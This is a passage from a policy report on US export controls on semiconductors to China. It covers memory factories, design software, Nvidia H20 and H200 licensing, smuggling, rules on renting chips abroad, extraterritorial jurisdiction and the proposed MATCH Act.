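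BIS does not accept Chinese-owned companies as approved designers. Together, the two rules therefore seem to treat every chip that a Chinese company orders at 16/14 nanometres or below as a restricted AI chip, even if it is meant for a phone. That would restrict Chinese designers far more broadly than the restriction aimed at Huawei, and it would send some of their orders to SMIC.

The rule also hurts South Korea. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and small designers in South-East Asia had used them to get chips shipped without a licence. These designers now need approval from Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already moved the deadline for applications from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, designers in Taiwan and the listed countries keep their exemption for only 180 days while their applications are pending.

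### Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash in Dalian, at a plant it took over from Intel. The Xi'an factory makes roughly a third or more of Samsung's flash, and the Wuxi factory makes roughly a third or more of SK Hynix's working memory. TSMC's factory in Nanjing is less important to the company and makes older chips, at 16 nanometres and above.

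These factories all use American machines, so the controls of October 2022 could have stopped their owners from replacing or upgrading equipment. BIS first gave the companies temporary permission to continue, then made their factories "validated end users", which let suppliers ship approved equipment without a separate licence each time. In August 2025 it announced that this status would end on 31 December. It planned to license equipment needed to keep the factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. Shortly before the deadline, Washington agreed instead to approvals for 2026, which let the factories keep operating but must be renewed every year.

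SK Hynix has since linked its plans for a new American factory to permission for its US subsidiary, Solidigm, to install more flash-memory equipment in unused space at Dalian, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *World’s most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026). TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reports a planned American investment of about $45 billion in two factories in Marcy, New York. SK Hynix argues that higher output in Dalian would help pay for them. In early November US officials were still holding up the licences, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

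Washington has a reasonable case for refusing to let SK Hynix add machines in Dalian. Each one increases chipmaking capacity in China and gives Beijing another foreign asset to threaten in a dispute. On the other hand, Dalian makes flash memory rather than HBM, and if SK Hynix cannot expand there, China's YMTC will probably take some of the sales. The US also depends on South Korea for the memory in its AI processors, and *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) treats Korean cooperation as essential to American policy.

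### What design software does

Synopsys and Cadence are based in California. Siemens EDA belongs to the German group Siemens, which created it by buying Mentor Graphics of Oregon in 2017. All three sell a wide range of tools. Synopsys is strongest in synthesis, which turns an engineer's description of what a chip should do into a network of logic gates, and in checking that signals arrive on time. It also licenses ready-made circuit blocks. Cadence is especially strong in analogue circuits, which engineers lay out largely by hand. Siemens EDA's best-known product, Calibre, checks the finished layout against thousands of manufacturing rules before the foundry makes the masks.

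A design tool is useful only with accurate data about the factory that will make the chip. Foundries supply these data in a design kit for each process and spend years testing the kits with the three main software companies. A Chinese competitor therefore needs a foundry's cooperation as well as good software. SMIC has strong reasons to cooperate with Chinese software companies, but TSMC has little reason to do so.

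Customers usually rent chip design software for a fixed period, and it runs only with a digital licence key. BIS specified in December 2024 that a key falls under the same controls as the software it unlocks, so a supplier cannot get around a ban by renewing the key for a copy already in China. BIS had restricted software for the newest kind of transistor, used at about 3 nanometres and below, since 2022, but Chinese designers could still buy tools for older processes.

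### The controls of May to July 2025

In late May 2025 BIS wrote to all three companies, requiring licences for almost all sales of chip-design software to China. Chinese customers lost access to support and updates within days. The measure also hurt the sellers immediately, and Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts. China had provided about 16 per cent of Synopsys' revenue in its 2024 financial year and about 12 per cent of Cadence's.

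BIS lifted the requirement on 2 July, after about six weeks, as part of a deal in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports. The US also lifted limits on ethane and aircraft-engine exports, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software requirement contributed to the deal. President Trump threatened controls on "critical software" again in October 2025 and dropped the threat after another agreement.

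The six-week ban was too short to show what a lasting one would do, because designing an advanced chip takes a year or more and engineers could keep using software for which they already had keys. The threat mattered because a longer ban would have done much more harm, with keys expiring one after another and no design kits for new processes. But even the brief ban hurt the sellers after it ended. In September Synopsys blamed poor results partly on the restrictions, which it said had disrupted new design projects in China. Chinese customers also learned that Washington could cut off their tools without warning and might do so for reasons unrelated to chips.

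### Chinese design tools

Empyrean, China's largest design-software company, has complete sets of tools for designing analogue chips and display panels, and sells tools for many of the steps in designing digital chips. Huawei said in 2023 that it had worked with Chinese partners to develop design software for chips at 14 nanometres and above. Chinese companies can already design power-management chips and simple controllers largely without American software.

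A large AI processor is much harder to design. The tools have to place billions of transistors, route the wires between them and check timing and heat across the whole chip. Each tool passes its results to the next, so a weakness at one stage affects later ones, and designers who mix Chinese and American tools have to make them work together. A mistake found only after manufacture can waste months and millions of dollars, so designers are reluctant to try an unproven tool on their most important product.

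Chinese designers could also use unlicensed copies of foreign software. These would keep working reasonably well for SMIC's existing processes, since software does not wear out as machines do. They would become less useful as SMIC changed its processes, unless Chinese engineers could adapt them without the suppliers' help.

### Speed, enforcement and replacement

| Input | How soon a cut-off hurts | How easily governments can enforce it | How soon China could replace it |
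|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | When stockpiles run out, perhaps after a year or more | Only three makers, but stacks are small and easy to resell | Limited output from late 2026, with several more years to match foreign quality |
| Advanced contract manufacturing | Within months, unless the designer has a stockpile | Very few foundries, but customers can hide behind other companies | Already possible at 7 nanometres at higher cost, with much smaller features dependent on EUV |
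| Design software | Within days for support, but a year or more for finished chips | Suppliers can quickly stop keys and updates, but not illegal copies | Already possible for simpler chips, with many years for the most advanced |

The estimates of how long it would take to replace memory and software are rough judgements. CXMT's production over the next year will be a good test of the memory estimate. If its yields rise from 20 to 60 per cent, the same number of wafers will provide enough memory for three times as many processors.

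Contract manufacturing looks like the most durable of the three chokepoints, because SMIC cannot match TSMC without better lithography machines, which China may not have until well into the 2030s. But memory was probably the tighter constraint in late 2026, since Chinese designers had trouble finding enough memory stacks for the processors they could already make. A ban on design software is convenient in negotiations because Washington can impose or lift it with a letter. Each time it does, Chinese designers have more reason to put up with Empyrean's weaker tools.

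## Finished AI chips and rented computing power

A Chinese company that buys finished processors from Nvidia or its American rival AMD does not need CXMT's memory, SMIC's production capacity or Empyrean's software. It can also rent processors in another country and use them over the internet. Washington has changed its limit on direct sales several times, but it put few restrictions on renting until November 2026.

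### How the rules measure a chip

AI software spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. US rules measure how fast a chip can do this with a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

$$
\text{TPP}=\text{trillions of operations per second}\times\text{bit length}
$$

Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, and the formula corrects for this. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, its highest score counts.

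The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon built with the type of transistor used at advanced nodes counts towards the area.

Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*. Its area is 826 square millimetres, so the calculation is

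$$
624\times 8=4{,}992\qquad\qquad\frac{4{,}992}{826}\approx 6.0
$$

A data-centre chip falls into the most restricted category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The A100 meets both tests. The density test stops a seller from avoiding the restriction by splitting the same circuitry across several smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an A100 into three, each piece would have a TPP of only 1,664, but its density would still be 6.0, so it would remain in the most restricted category.

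A second category covers weaker data-centre chips, with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters can sometimes ship these after notifying BIS, without a full licence. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres fall outside both categories unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Performance density |
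|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 |

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

Nvidia designed the H20 for China around these limits, with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2. It had also adapted a chip to the earlier limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips only if they scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, so a fast connection matters. Nvidia slowed the A100's connection to 400 gigabytes a second, left its calculating speed unchanged, and sold it in China as the A800.

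The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added a measure of performance density. In the same document, BIS said it had given industry so little warning in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. By that reasoning, allowing A800 sales for a year was a serious lapse.

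The 2023 limits did not cover memory, and the H20 has plenty of it. The chip does only about 15 per cent as many calculations a second as an H200, which makes it poor for training models. But it is good for running them because it can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100, Nvidia's best chip when the H20 was designed. For the 70-gigabyte model in the earlier memory example, an H20 could produce about 57 fragments of text a second and an H100 about 48.

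In November 2024 the Chinese internet company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a language model trained on H20s that matched the best openly available models on several tests. Tencent's engineers used lower-precision numbers where they could and divided the model among many processors. Gupta and colleagues conclude that performance limits are futile, because better software gets more work out of permitted chips. The example shows that a chip under the limit can train a competitive model, but not how much time and electricity Tencent needed. American companies can use the same techniques on faster chips.

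### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped sales. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed, which closed the gap in the 2023 limits. The administration reversed itself three months later, and BIS began issuing licences in August after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia at the end of July over suspected security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

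In December 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The government's share rose to 25 per cent, this time collected as a tariff. Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States before sending them to China, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes. This route lets the government tax the chips legally, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports.

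BIS wrote the decision into its rules on 15 January 2026. As the Federal Register (2026) sets out, officials now judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory that delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, just qualifies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at about 36,000, do not. The exporter must also show that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and foundries will not divert capacity from them;
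- shipments of the product to China will stay at or below half of what the company has shipped to users in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and will report any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries or territories;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment.

The policy did not cover Chinese companies' data centres abroad, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for chips going to them. On paper, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore had a better chance of getting an H200 in Beijing than in Malaysia.

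### Approved in Washington, held up in Beijing

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports these figures from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 43,000 to Baidu. AMD's approvals included 75,000 each for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. Shipments to China are capped at half of US shipments, so delivering all 879,000 would require American customers to have received at least 1.76 million chips of the same models.

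The records mark the sales "Approved, not shipped", and for months almost nothing shipped. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) makes clear in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

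By then Beijing was the main obstacle. In August it let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company had to keep most of the chips Washington allowed it to buy outside the mainland. Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

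On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending 25 October. Kress gave no reason, and Reuters could not establish whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions alone could explain it, but Nvidia also faced new American rules and a scandal over its links to a company suspected of smuggling.

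Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since it would mean a price of $4,000 each. A Chinese university agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each for two H200 cards. At an assumed wholesale price of $25,000, Nvidia would have sold 96,000 chips that quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as revenue, the chips came through other sellers or in other quarters, or the estimate is far too high.

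### Whether to sell

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until 12 November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument rests largely on software. Engineers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with its tools, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting them. While Chinese engineers stay with Nvidia, Huawei and other Chinese designers have fewer customers and learn less from them. Selling also preserves some leverage for Washington, which can threaten to cut off the supply. The revenue pays for American research, and the H200 is an older chip, so Chinese companies that bought it would still be behind American ones.

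Opponents of the sales argue that finished H200s relieve the shortage of AI processors that the controls on machines, memory and foundry services are meant to create. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM3E and each MI325X contains eight, so 879,000 chips would bring at least 5.3 million stacks into China. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, CXMT would need roughly 280,000 to 420,000 wafers to make that many at its current yields. The number of approved processors is also close to the million that Huawei could assemble from the chips it obtained from TSMC. Allied governments have also noticed the contradiction, and they resent giving up machine sales while Washington approves chip sales.

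Events in 2026 weakened the case for selling. Sales were supposed to keep China dependent on American chips, but Beijing mostly refused them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than go on relying on better Nvidia hardware. The research argument also looks weak for now, since Kress said that orders for newer chips would protect Nvidia's overall revenue. Supporters can fairly reply that Beijing's refusal proves their point, because a government would hardly turn away chips its companies want unless it believed that imports would hold back Chinese designers. But imports can help Washington in this way only if Beijing lets them in.

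There is good evidence of the shortage that opponents want to preserve. By late October, a quoted price in mainland China for a server with eight H200s was about triple that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). But nobody confirmed a sale at that price, and memory had become more expensive everywhere. Beijing was also causing part of the shortage by leaving chips in Hong Kong. Too few H200s reached Chinese companies in 2026 to show how much large sales would help them.

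The year showed that an American licence gives Beijing a choice. It can admit a few thousand chips where the shortage is worst and keep the rest out to protect Huawei's market, easing the shortage somewhat without making China much more dependent. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips already there have passed the American controls, and their release depends mainly on Beijing. Beijing's control over which chips enter is a strong argument for approving fewer at a time. Some in Congress would go further. By early December the House's annual defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, which in its original form would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales.

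### Resale and smuggling

Restricted chips also reach China without a licence. A company outside China may buy them legally and resell them, or traders may buy surplus stock. The quantities are very uncertain. In 2025 researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That central estimate is more than the number of H200s that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales could plausibly have included.

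Prosecutors have proved much smaller amounts. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the US Justice Department made public a case about a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty.

The most prominent investigation of 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that buys from Nvidia. Huang resigned after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). A headline published alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links their relationship to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At an assumed $35,000 a chip, that is about 200,000 processors. The $7 billion figure comes from a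 news investigation and does not show how many of the sales broke the law.

House Democrats have asked for records, and lawmakers want to know whether government officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). California's attorney general has subpoenaed Nvidia over whether its chips reached China and whether it misled investors.

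Officials have also struggled to say what should happen to chips that Chinese companies already hold. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on a possible loophole that may have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad obtain Blackwell chips. At the July hearing, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga complained that the guidance let the companies keep the chips. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report themselves.

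### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent computing power abroad instead of smuggling chips. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to a Chinese customer that could not import them.

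Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell in China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told the outlet that some of this training may have taken place in data centres abroad. Nvidia's critics trace up to 20 per cent of its revenue to demand linked to China. The investment bank Jefferies expects the new restrictions to cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the coming year. Even the lower figure equals the price of 1.1 million processors, assuming $40,000 each. Some of the lost revenue would come from non-Chinese customers, but renting has probably given Chinese companies far more computing power than smuggling or licensed sales have.

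*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule that took effect on 19 November as the first policy response to the Huang scandal, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already been working on it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 760 H200s, while companies train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips.

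Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together towards the limit if they are linked to work as one. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Unless they belong to an American company, most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, whoever their customers are.

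For Washington, renting has one advantage over selling, because a rented chip stays outside China and its owner can cut the customer off, while a chip sold into China cannot be recovered. But a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips, copy it to China and keep using it after the rental ends. The advantage is therefore greater for running models, which takes computing power every day, than for training them. A ban on renting also pushes foreign data centres with Chinese customers towards chips from other suppliers, the outcome Huang warned of in China.

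### Checking where chips are

One proposed remedy for smuggling is to verify chips' locations remotely. The House defence bill also included the Chip Security Act, which in its original form would require such checks on exported AI chips and require sellers to report any that had been diverted. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a message from a server in Singapore takes no more than 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

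A location check needs little precision, and it would spare BIS from sending inspectors to count chips. A slow or missing reply is weaker evidence than a fast one, since the network may be congested or the owner may have switched the chip off, so officials would still need to follow up. Location checks also give Beijing another reason to refuse American chips. China's regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking features when it summoned Nvidia over the H20.

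A location check cannot detect renting, because a chip in Johor rented by a company in Beijing is still where its paperwork says it should be. Enforcing the November rule depends on data-centre operators finding out who their customers are and who owns those customers. Many of the operators are foreign companies, and Washington's main leverage over them is their need for more American chips.

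## How American law reaches foreign companies

The US government claims authority over many sales of chipmaking equipment that never crosses the American border, such as an etching machine that a Japanese company ships from Japan to a factory in Shanghai. It bases this claim on the American parts in a machine, the American technology used to make it, the identity of the buyer or the nationality of the people doing the work. It currently exempts most sales from Japan and the Netherlands, but the MATCH Act would end those exemptions for any ally whose own controls fall short of the American ones.

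A hypothetical sale shows how the four rules work. A Japanese company sells SMIC an etching machine for $5 million. The machine contains $600,000 worth of controlled American parts, and its control boards carry dozens of chips from several countries. BIS restricts this type of machine because advanced factories need it. An American engineer who works for the Japanese company will install it.

### American parts

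Under the de minimis rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. For goods going to China, the limit is normally 25 per cent of the price. A part counts only if it would need a licence to go to China by itself, so ordinary screws and cables count for nothing. For the example machine, the share is

$$
\frac{600{,}000}{5{,}000{,}000}=12\%
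$$

This is well below the limit. However, BIS has cut the limit to zero for some goods. Since December 2024, these have included the most advanced types of chipmaking machine if they contain an American-made chip. A $2 chip from a factory in Texas could therefore bring the whole $5 million machine under American law.

### American technology

The foreign direct product rule can apply to a machine with no American parts. It covers goods made abroad directly with American technology or software, and goods from factories whose essential equipment is a product of American technology. The rule stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020.

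BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, and it can now reach a foreign machine whose only link to American technology is a chip inside it. If a foundry in Taiwan uses an American deposition machine to make a simple controller chip, and a Japanese company puts that chip on a control board in its etching machine, the rule can cover the etching machine. Nearly every foundry uses some American equipment, and BIS has told exporters to treat even one chip in a machine as a sign that the rule may apply.

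Whether a machine needs a licence also depends on where it is going. One version of the rule covers the most advanced types of machine going anywhere in China. Another covers a much wider range of equipment going to certain companies on the Entity List, including SMIC. The example machine falls under both.

Neither version requires a licence for machines shipped from Japan, the Netherlands or about thirty other countries, most of them European. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not exempt. If the Japanese company shipped the same machine from a plant in Malaysia, it would need an American licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

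### The buyer and its owners

The Entity List applies only to goods already under American jurisdiction. A Japanese company could sell SMIC a machine with no American connection without asking BIS. SMIC's listing matters if the machine's American content is high. If a $5 million machine contained $1.5 million of controlled American parts, or 30 per cent of its price, the company would need a licence to sell it to SMIC, even from Japan.

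The list originally covered only the companies it named, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary and suppliers could sell to it until BIS listed the subsidiary too. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS adds the listed owners' shares together, so the restrictions would cover a factory in which two listed companies held 30 and 25 per cent.

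This affiliates rule also covered companies outside China, such as Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese parent was on the list. American pressure connected with the rule helped prompt the Dutch government to take control of Nexperia, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with Beijing. While the rule is suspended, a listed owner gives suppliers reason to investigate a customer but does not by itself trigger the licence requirement.

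### The engineer

The fourth rule applies to people and companies rather than goods. Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to help Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips, including by shipping or servicing equipment, even if the equipment contains nothing American. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

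BIS relaxed the rule a year later for people who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries. The engineer in the example can therefore install the Japanese machine at SMIC, but would need a licence to do the same work for a Chinese toolmaker.

| Rule | Would it restrict the sale to SMIC? | With the exemptions for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis, 25% limit | No, American parts are 12% of the price | No change |
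| De minimis, zero limit | Yes, if the machine contains an American-made chip | No American licence needed |
| Foreign direct product rule | Yes, because of the chips on its control boards | No American licence needed |
| Entity List | Yes, if another rule gives the US jurisdiction | No American licence needed unless American parts exceed 25% |
| US persons | Yes, the American engineer could not install it | The engineer can install it |

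The Japanese government therefore decides, and it has its own list of machines that need licences. The Dutch government would likewise decide on a Dutch immersion machine with a light source from Cymer in California, provided controlled American parts made up no more than a quarter of the machine's price.

### What the MATCH Act covers

Baumgartner's June 2026 amendment is the fullest public account of how the MATCH Act would work. It would restrict some machines throughout China and almost all supplies to certain Chinese factories.

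The China-wide list would include, at a minimum, the equipment in BIS's two main categories for making and testing chips. It would also include every DUV lithography machine that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, however accurately it aligns them. Khan and Flynn proposed this limit in 2020, and it separates immersion machines from older ones. With *k*₁ at its minimum of 0.25, an immersion machine can print features of about 36 nanometres, while the best machine without immersion reaches about 52.

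The restricted factories would include any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. Suppliers would need a licence to send these plants almost anything, and officials would normally refuse one. The amendment would cover foreign items with any controlled American content, however little, and items containing chips presumed to come from American technology. Factories in China that already belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, would be exempt while they remained foreign-owned.

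The June text of the bill would require a licence for servicing, though supporters and opponents often describe this as a ban. Officials would have to certify to Congress that they judged servicing applications by the same standard as sales, which means normally refusing them. The bill defines servicing broadly, covering repairs, calibration, software updates, staff training and remote troubleshooting, so an ASML engineer would need a licence even to talk a SMIC technician through a fault by telephone.

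### The deadline for allies

The June text gives allied governments a fixed period in which to adopt matching controls:

- Immediately after the bill becomes law, US officials open talks with the allies.
- Within 90 days, officials identify the machines and factories to restrict.
- Within 120 days, they report to Congress on the talks.
- Within 240 days, they either certify that all the relevant allies have matching controls or name those that don't.
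- The Commerce Department then has to extend American controls to equipment from the countries named.

The department could postpone the 240-day deadline once, by up to 60 days, if it first certified that the delay served national security and that an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps to adopt the controls. If a country adopted the controls later, officials could lift the American controls on its equipment. Officials would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own controls, including by granting licences too freely. The measure would expire after five years.

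If Japan had not adopted matching controls by the deadline, the maker of the example machine would lose its exemptions. The machine would then fall under American jurisdiction whether its American parts made up 12 per cent of its price or 1 per cent, and BIS would normally refuse a licence to ship it to SMIC.

The bill went through several versions. CNAS described the original, which senators and representatives introduced on 2 April.

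| | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Waiver | Extra time for talks on national-security grounds | One extension of up to 60 days |
| Chinese chipmakers | SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already under US restrictions, plus any plant making advanced chips |
| Servicing at restricted factories | Prohibited | Licence required |

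A longer deadline gives allies a better chance to change their rules, but also gives Chinese buyers more time to stockpile. At its 2025 rate, China would import about 39 more DUV machines in 150 days and about 78 in 300 days, the longest deadline the June text allows.

The negotiated version released on 8 December is softer than the original, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council. He said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical machines that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

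### The case for a deadline

CNAS argues that the current controls leave important gaps, mainly sales of older immersion machines and the servicing of installed ones. No allied government wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market, because another country's companies could take the sales. A common deadline is supposed to solve this problem, because each government would know that its rivals faced the same restrictions and that refusing to join would not save its own companies' sales.

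This argument is strongest for competitors such as Tokyo Electron and Lam, which sell similar etching machines. It is weaker for ASML, which has almost no foreign competition in immersion lithography. If ASML moved first, it would mainly lose sales to Chinese customers rather than market share to foreign rivals.

The June text also protects American companies' competitive position. It says that nothing in it directs officials to impose unilateral American controls where allied controls lack the same practical effect. Officials also could not use the waiver in a way that harmed American companies' lead over allied ones. Supporters call this a level playing field, but the allies can reasonably suspect that the bill is about American companies' sales as well as national security.

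CNAS concedes that the allies can fairly resent Washington's approval of AI chip sales, and says the United States should tighten its chip controls too. The December defence bill would partly do this by banning exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to McGuire. But Nvidia has never had permission to sell those chips there, so a ban would cost it little compared with what ASML would lose.

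### Doubts about the diplomacy

CSIS thinks a mandate from Congress would make cooperation harder. The Dutch and Japanese governments have often tightened their rules quietly to avoid provoking Beijing. A public American deadline would make that impossible, and any concession would look like obedience to Washington. American tariffs on European goods and threats against a NATO ally have also made it harder for European politicians to agree to such a demand.

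The same paper claims that the two governments cannot restrict goods on their own unless the Wassenaar Arrangement lists them. Its 42 member countries decide by consensus which military and dual-use goods they should control. The claim is too strong, since both governments imposed licence requirements on unlisted chipmaking machines in 2023.

CSIS makes a stronger argument about how long such changes take. After the agreement of late January 2023, Japan took about 180 days to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands about 220. Both would have missed the 150-day deadline in the April bill. They would have met the 240-day deadline in the June version, Japan by about 60 days and the Netherlands by about 20. But in 2023 both countries had already agreed on what to control, whereas the Dutch government now opposes the controls themselves.

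American officials may also struggle to conduct the talks. BIS has lost many experienced staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements, and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments. The European Union cannot settle the matter for its members either, because each country enforces its own export controls.

CSIS also objects to the bill's breadth. The bill would restrict CXMT and YMTC during a worldwide memory shortage, which could raise prices for buyers outside China. CNAS would answer that a company making ordinary memory can also develop HBM for Chinese AI processors. Both points apply to CXMT. A narrower bill could restrict only the equipment CXMT needs for HBM, but many of the same machines are also used to make ordinary memory.

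### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects above all to losing control over its own policy. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said that "the Netherlands decides its own export control policy" (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

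Supporters can argue that a country is entitled to set conditions on the use of its own technology. The Dutch government does this when it licenses ASML's exports. The argument is reasonable for Cymer's light sources, which American engineers developed in California, but much less convincing for a Dutch machine whose only American connection is a Taiwanese chip made partly with American equipment.

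ABC News reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary because rules and agreements already exist. But the gaps that CNAS describes are real, even if one disagrees with the American approach to closing them.

The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, has argued that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage, according to a headline alongside The Hague Insider's *Inside the Dutch lobby against the MATCH Act* (2026). The machines are generations behind ASML's best and would not put China ahead. They could still help it catch up, which the bill is meant to prevent. SMIC used immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips.

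Dutch members of parliament argue in a letter to Congress that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they are meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has likewise warned that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking, while CNAS replies that sales and servicing already do so.

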